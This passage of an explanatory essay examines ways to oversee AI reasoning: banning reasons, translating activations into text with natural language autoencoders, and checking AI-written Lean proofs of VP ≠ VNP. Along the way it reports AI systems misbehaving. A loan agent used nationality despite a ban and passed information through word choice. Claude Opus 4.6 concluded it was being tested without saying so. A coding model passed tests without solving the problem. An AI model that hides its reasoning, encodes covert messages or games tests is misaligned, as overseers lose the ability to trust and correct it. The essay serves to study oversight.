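| Translate unfamiliar reasons | Kept if people judge it correctly | Removed if people judge them correctly | An accurate translation and a way to test it |
| Check only the results | Kept | Kept unless they cause failures that the check detects | A reliable check |

The earlier three-cue example had a cue people cite, a valid cue they miss and a known shortcut. Suppose there is also a second shortcut of strength 1 that nobody knows about. A model that may use anything except the known shortcut is right 95.8% of the time under training conditions. Its accuracy falls to 87.6% if the unknown shortcut becomes noise, and to 71.8% if that shortcut reverses. A model that may use only the cue people cite scores 84.1% in all three cases. So forbidding only the known shortcut gives higher accuracy than permitting only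 the human cue if the unknown shortcut stops working, but lower accuracy if it reverses.

Translation could beat both. If people learn about the two unfamiliar cues and keep the valid one, the model scores 92.1% whatever happens to the shortcuts. If they keep the unknown shortcut instead, the model also scores 92.1% under training conditions, but 76.0% if that shortcut becomes noise and 50% if it reverses. The overseer therefore can't tell from accuracy under training conditions whether people judged the translation correctly.

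Forbidding a reason also works only if the overseer can recognise when the model uses it. In the loan task, banning the agent from mentioning nationality didn't stop it from using nationality. Penalising the reasoning a model displays can change what the model displays more than how it behaves, much as training a model's attributions can leave it relying on the same evidence as before. Removing the forbidden information from the input can make a ban more effective, but only if researchers can find everything in the input that reveals it.

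Allowing a model to use only human reasons makes most sense when an undetected error would be disastrous and a somewhat worse answer is acceptable. MONA applies this policy to plans, while permitting masks and concept bottlenecks apply it to evidence. Process supervision comes close when human judges reject reasoning steps they don't recognise.

### Translating what happens inside a model

The simplest way to learn a language model's reasons is to read the reasoning it writes out before answering, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that people can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. An overseer who reads only the written reasoning may miss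 more and more of what led to an answer.

Anthropic's team has therefore put more effort into monitoring a model's activations. For years the team's main goal was to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how those parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

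A complete explanation has proved difficult, but turning activations into text is going better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to do this together. One copy, the verbalizer *V*, receives a list of activations *h* and writes a description in ordinary language. The other, the reconstructor *R*, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the difference between

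*h* and *R*(*V*(*h*))

so the description has to contain information about the activations. Nobody needs to supply correct descriptions, which is an advantage over the reporter in the diamond example. If the verbalizer wrote only what a person would expect the model to be thinking, the reconstructor would lack the information that makes the activations different from that expectation, and the loss would stay high.

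The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the researchers tried. When they used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model had concluded it was being tested but hadn't said so. They confirmed their findings with other methods. AI agents that could read the descriptions were also better at working out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

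However, the training directly rewards descriptions only for being useful to the reconstructor, not for being true or understandable to people. Two models trained together could in principle pass information through word choice or tone, as the loan agent did, while the sentences meant something else to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions read as plausible accounts of what is happening inside the model, but plausible accounts can be wrong, so independent confirmation matters.

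Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors on its products, but Lindsey says the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, and that researchers don't yet understand well how effective they are or where they fail.

Even an accurate translation has to use concepts people have. ARC, which published the work on eliciting latent knowledge, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world to a person's. "The camera shows a fake" is easy to express in human terms once someone knows it. The slurred wave needed a new description, and it accounted for only a small part of what the heart-risk network used. The rest may have no short description, and an overseer who accepts only what someone has translated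 would still lose it.

### Checking a result without understanding it

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The mathematician Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in the late 1970s as a simpler relative of P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Valiant's conjecture concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, the two formulas still differ only in their plus and minus signs. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but the proofs establish that there is no comparably fast way to compute the permanent by adding and multiplying.

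"Fast" here means that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the number of rows. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about

exp(*c* · (log *n*)^(4/3))

operations for some constant *c*, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power *n*ᵏ is the same as exp(*k* · log *n*). Since (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log *n*, no fixed power is enough. The results hold in every number system except those in which adding and subtracting are the same, where the permanent and the determinant are equal.

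Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's 70-page paper comes with 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's with 440,000. The computer accepts a step if it follows from the earlier ones, even if a mathematician would find it strange. An overseer who relies on this check doesn't need to restrict the model to human methods or understand the methods it used.

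Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem stated in the file, but not that this is the theorem people had in mind. If the file defined the permanent incorrectly, every step could be valid and the result would still be about something else. So people still have to read the definitions and assumptions, which is far less work than following the whole proof.

People can have good reason to accept a proof before they understand it. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, could not read its proof without help from AI. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model to state two of the proof's central claims clearly, it did so by combining statements from all over the paper. Henry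 Yuen had a similar experience with an AI proof that extended a theorem Yuen had proved in 2016. Yuen recognised the starting point and thought that specialists in other fields probably knew the techniques, but found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning opaque. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen treated the existence of a Lean version as reason enough to presume the proof correct before digesting it.

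Few other tasks have a checker like Lean. A written proof contains everything needed to decide whether it is valid, but checking a treatment plan on paper can't show whether the patient will survive. Mathematicians can also state exactly what they want proved. In the coding task, the tests were supposed to specify what the program should do, but a model could pass all of them without solving the problem. For a system that advises people or guards a diamond, most of the difficulty is in writing down what counts as success.

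Failed attempts in mathematics also harm nobody, and a model can try again even after Lean rejects a thousand of its proofs. A hospital that tested treatment plans this way would discover the bad ones by harming patients. The nearest medical equivalent of a proof checker is a randomised trial, which can take years and directly tests only the treatments, patients and outcomes that its designers chose.
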